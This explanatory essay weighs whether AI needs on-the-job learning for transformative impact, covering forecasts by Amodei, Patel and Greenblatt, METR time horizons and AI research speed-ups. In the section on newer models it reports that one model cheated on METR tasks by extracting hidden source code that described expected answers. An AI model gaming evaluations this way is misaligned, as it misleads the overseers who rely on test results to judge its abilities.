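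Both men are right about code, so the remaining question is how much of the work in other jobs is written down, or could be. Code is complete enough to run, and tests show whether a change works. A video editor's old projects show what she cut but usually not why. Amodei answered that an agent could watch past interviews, study the history of edits, read the audience's comments and ask the staff questions. That may work, but only if the agent can use all the software where those records are kept.

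Amodei's and Patel's dates are closer than their arguments suggest. Amodei gave about even odds that within one to three years, or between 2027 and 2029, AI would match an editor with six months' experience. Patel gave even odds of the same ability by 2032.

Amodei and Patel also have different standards in mind. Patel put the world's annual wages at more than $50 trillion. If AI companies earned $2 trillion a year, their revenue would be enormous but still less than 4% of those wages. Amodei could therefore be right about revenue while Patel is right that AI has not replaced most labour.

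### Notes as a substitute

*Prosaic Continual Learning* defends a third position, that long contexts and written memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Two writers quoted in *Transformer* hold similar views. Nathan Lambert of the Allen Institute for AI expects larger systems to produce something indistinguishable from human learning without a new method. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thinks models could be transformational even if they stayed near their current level and never learned on the job.

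Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, objected more specifically in a reply to Patel's June essay. He argued that agents were then worse at programming tasks than people given three hours, and that because people gain little experience in that time, the gap had to come from something else, such as poor planning or confusion. He also thought that fairly simple training could fix the problems Patel had with using models for his podcast, but that no company had yet made this training into an easy-to-use product.

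This was a strong argument in 2025, but it gets weaker as agents improve. Once an agent performs as well as a new employee on their first day, the difference between a new employee and one with six months' experience matters more.

Three questions separate these positions, and each could in principle have an observable answer:

| Question | What would suggest yes | What would suggest no |
|---|---|---|
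| Does transformative AI require learning during use? | Models keep improving on separate tasks, but companies go on hiring people for the same jobs | Agents with fixed weights take over whole jobs in many industries |
| Do notes supply enough of it? | An agent with six months of notes works as well as a person with six months' experience | The agent stops improving after a few weeks, however much it writes down |
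| Do gains compound across copies and over months? | Agents that share a record keep pulling ahead of agents that don't | The lead levels off, or shared mistakes cancel it |

Published tests are too short to settle the last two. The longest sequence in CL-Bench has 120 problems, and its agents gained a lot from remembering facts but almost nothing from playing 120 hands of poker.

### The overhang argument

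A fourth view is that learning through the weights is nearly ready and would shorten timelines abruptly. On this view, models have become strong in most other ways while this ability lagged, so adding it would release a lot of unused potential at once. Forecasters call such unused potential an overhang.

In his reply, Greenblatt roughly calculates the size of the jump in capability. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime and that AI companies will soon use 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth, for one training run. If a model could learn as much from each experience as a person does, with a similar amount of computation, existing computers would be enough to make it far more capable than any human. But the jump would be smaller and slower if efficient learning needed much more computation per example.

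In June 2025, Patel also expected a sudden increase in the value of models once they could learn on the job. Copies could work in every profession and combine what they learned, so one model would in effect learn every job at once. By December he expected a more gradual increase. He compared continual learning to in-context learning, which GPT-3 demonstrated in 2020 and researchers are still improving. He expected companies to release early, flawed versions and competitors to copy them.

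The research so far looks more like the gradual version. Search Engine Journal's *Google’s Next Update Won’t Touch The Index, And Nobody Will Announce It* describes a method, published by Google Research in October 2026, in which a model periodically stops taking input and moves recent information into its long-term weights. The model learned new languages in sequence with almost no loss of the earlier ones. In November, researchers at the University of Illinois and elsewhere reported that a model with 27 billion weights had edited some of them itself and gained up to 6.6 points on a mathematics test. But each session started again from the original weights, so the gains did not accumulate (The Rio Times, *Preprint Says AI Model Rewrote Own Weights*, 2026). Neither result is close to six months of learning in an office, so Douglas's forecast for 2026 looks too optimistic on the public evidence.

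Models with separate weights for each customer would also spread more slowly because they are inefficient to serve. Providers run a model efficiently by processing thousands of requests at once with the same weights. Patel estimates that the best number for one large model is more than 2,400 simultaneous requests, and that serving a single user with a personal set of weights might be a hundred times less efficient. Large companies would therefore benefit first, unless a small adapter could hold what each customer's model had learned.

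Notes make an abrupt jump less likely when weight-learning arrives. If agents already get part of the benefit from written memory, a weight-learning method would add only the remainder. Better notes could also bring the early effects of AI forward.

### One worker, one agent and a thousand agents

Whether gains compound matters more for a long forecast than the size of any single gain. An invented example shows why. Suppose the time for a task falls by a fixed fraction c each time experience doubles:

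T = T₀ × (1 − c)^log₂(1 + E)

T₀ is the time a task takes without experience, and E is the number of similar tasks already completed. A worker starts at 10 hours, does one task a day and has c = 20%. An agent starts at 5 hours but retains nothing between tasks. In another company, 1,000 agents each do one task a day and share their notes. These agents have c = 5% because notes leave out much of what a person would learn. The last column shows the same 1,000 agents if they could learn as well as the worker.

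| Days of work | Worker | Agent that restarts | 1,000 agents with notes | 1,000 agents that learn like the worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours | 5 hours |
| 10 | 4.6 hours | 5 hours | 2.5 hours | 15 minutes |
| 100 | 2.3 hours | 5 hours | 2.1 hours | 7 minutes |
| 250 | 1.7 hours | 5 hours | 2.0 hours | 5 minutes |

The worker becomes faster than the restarting agent after eight tasks. The agents with notes do much better because they collect as many experiences in one day as the worker does in four years, but the worker still overtakes them after about 128 working days, or six months. Patel thinks a human editor becomes hard to replace at roughly the same point.

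Running 10,000 agents instead of 1,000 would cut the time by only another 16%. This matches Patel's guess in December that returns to learning from deployment would diminish as the number of copies grew. Better learning matters far more than extra copies, and the last column shows why Patel expects such large effects if AI ever learns the way people do.

The formula leaves out two problems. First, real tasks differ, so a note from one may be useless in the next. Second, if one copy of the agent saves a false rule, 999 others can repeat it the next morning, whereas a human worker's false belief usually affects only that worker's tasks. The 5% is not an estimate, because no published test measures how fast a large group of agents improves over months.

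### What a time horizon leaves out

Many forecasts rely on time horizons from METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. METR measures a task's difficulty by how long it would take a human expert. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time.

The tasks used to measure a model's time horizon are separate, so a model can have a longer horizon than its predecessor without learning anything from one task to the next. Suppose an agent has a constant 6% chance of making a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. Its horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is ln(0.5) / ln(0.94) = 11.2 hours. If a new model has a 3% chance, its horizon is 22.8 hours, about twice as long, because it makes fewer mistakes. This is true even if both agents start every task with an empty memory.

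Long tasks require memory within the task. An agent that finishes a month-long project has to keep track of what it found in the first week, so it needs compaction, notes or a very large context window. As time horizons reach weeks and months, the measure will depend more on the kind of memory Patel has in mind. A six-month editing job could count as one long task, although it would be hard to score.

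Current measurements don't reach that far. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reports a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. The interval is wide because the model solved nearly all of METR's tasks. Cotra, who now works at METR, had predicted in January that the best model would reach 24 hours by the end of the year, but by March she considered her forecasts for software much too conservative.

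Newer models have been even harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the result depended heavily on how METR treated cheating. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. No public model that METR had tested in its standard harness had a higher rate of detected cheating. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) again reported fast progress and growing difficulty in measuring it.

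Forecasts also depend heavily on the kind of task. For software tasks that are easy to check and need few new ideas, Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* forecasts a time horizon of years to decades at 50% reliability by the end of 2026. At 90% reliability, it forecasts hours or days.

Real research work is harder for agents. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours and 35% of those that would take four to eight, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). In March the figures were 23% and 13%. The agents still failed more than half of these tasks in November, although the tasks were much shorter than the 12 hours that METR had measured for an older model.

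In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam uses data from OpenAI and Google to argue that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do at work. The gap between these forecasts and agents' performance at work is real, but its cause is less clear. Agents may lack the unwritten knowledge that employees have, as Patel would expect. Real tasks also have vaguer goals than benchmark tasks, and OpenAI warns that its staff may have changed which tasks they give to agents as the models improved.

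### Learning on the job in AI 2027

*AI 2027*, a 2025 scenario of very rapid progress from the AI Futures Project, explicitly includes continual learning. One of its writers explained in a reply to Patel's June essay that the scenario moves gradually from today's models to ones that learn all the time. Developers add a round of training every week, then every day, using more and more data from real work. They have a crude version of continual learning in early 2027 and better methods by the middle of the year.

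The writer gave a 50% chance that AI would be able to learn flexibly on the job by the end of 2028, four years before Patel's date, and thought this was their only serious disagreement. In this forecast, AI can automate research before it can learn on the job. It first becomes extremely good at programming, which speeds up AI research, and the faster research then solves continual learning.

Researchers have looked for a human-like learning method for decades, and Patel finds it implausible that an AI that can't learn as a child does will be the one to find it. Greenblatt disagrees. He expects AI to fully automate AI research before it matches the best human learners, because it can use far more data and computation, and because training one model once improves every copy.

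Forecasts depend most on whether AI research requires learning on the job. If it does, agents' lack of this ability delays everything that follows. If it doesn't, poor memory in ordinary jobs may be a temporary problem that automated researchers solve. Extrapolating time horizons alone can't distinguish these cases, because the extrapolation has no separate term for what an agent retains between tasks.

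### Signs from AI research

Anthropic gave METR access to internal data and staff from 12 August to 29 October 2026. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR concluded Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed about 80% of the extra speed to the use of AI. If that is right, AI alone would have made progress about 1.8 times as fast. In February, Amodei had estimated that coding models made the company's work 15% to 20% faster, though he may have meant a somewhat different quantity.

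In an earlier review of Claude Opus 5.5, METR examined whether AI was already speeding up research dramatically, but it had only ten working days of access and five tasks for its own tests of the model. Anthropic's September report on the model put the speed-up at 1.5 times or more, according to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. Zvi adds that Greenblatt had expected only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, and that the new estimate puts progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Anthropic has warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatic acceleration, according to Zvi's *AI #193*.

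The evidence has serious limits. Anthropic removed most of the data that METR found most useful, so outsiders have to trust METR's judgement. The index covers tasks that are easy to check, which may exaggerate the improvement, and progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR saw no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but was not confident about this.

Even if the estimate is right, it does not refute Patel. Researchers told METR that AI mostly assists them and makes few fully independent contributions. The people on the team still have experience from earlier projects, so they can supply much of what the agents lack. OpenAI's figures fit the same pattern. By October, a typical researcher there used 5.7 eight-hour workdays of agent time for each day of their own, and more than two-thirds ran at least four agents at once. Yet staff credited people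 with most of the main ideas behind GPT-6 Astra and believed people were still better at choosing promising research directions. That kind of judgement is hard to capture in notes. One researcher was not at all sure that the human advantage would last.

The agents' results also varied too much between tasks for memory to be the only problem. They succeeded 79% of the time when monitoring model training and 72% when answering technical questions, but only 25% when writing code for running models. Writing that code requires knowledge of the existing system, but it is also difficult in itself.

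None of these figures isolates the contribution of memory, because the companies changed their models, their harnesses, the number of agents and the tasks they assigned between March and November. Tam and colleagues did isolate it on benchmark problems, but their agents worked on one fixed problem at a time. A more informative experiment would give two similar research teams the same model for six months and let only one team's agents keep their notes. If the difference between the teams grew each month, that would be a good reason to move forecasts of transformative AI earlier. If it stayed at a few per cent, improvements in the models themselves would matter much more than memory.
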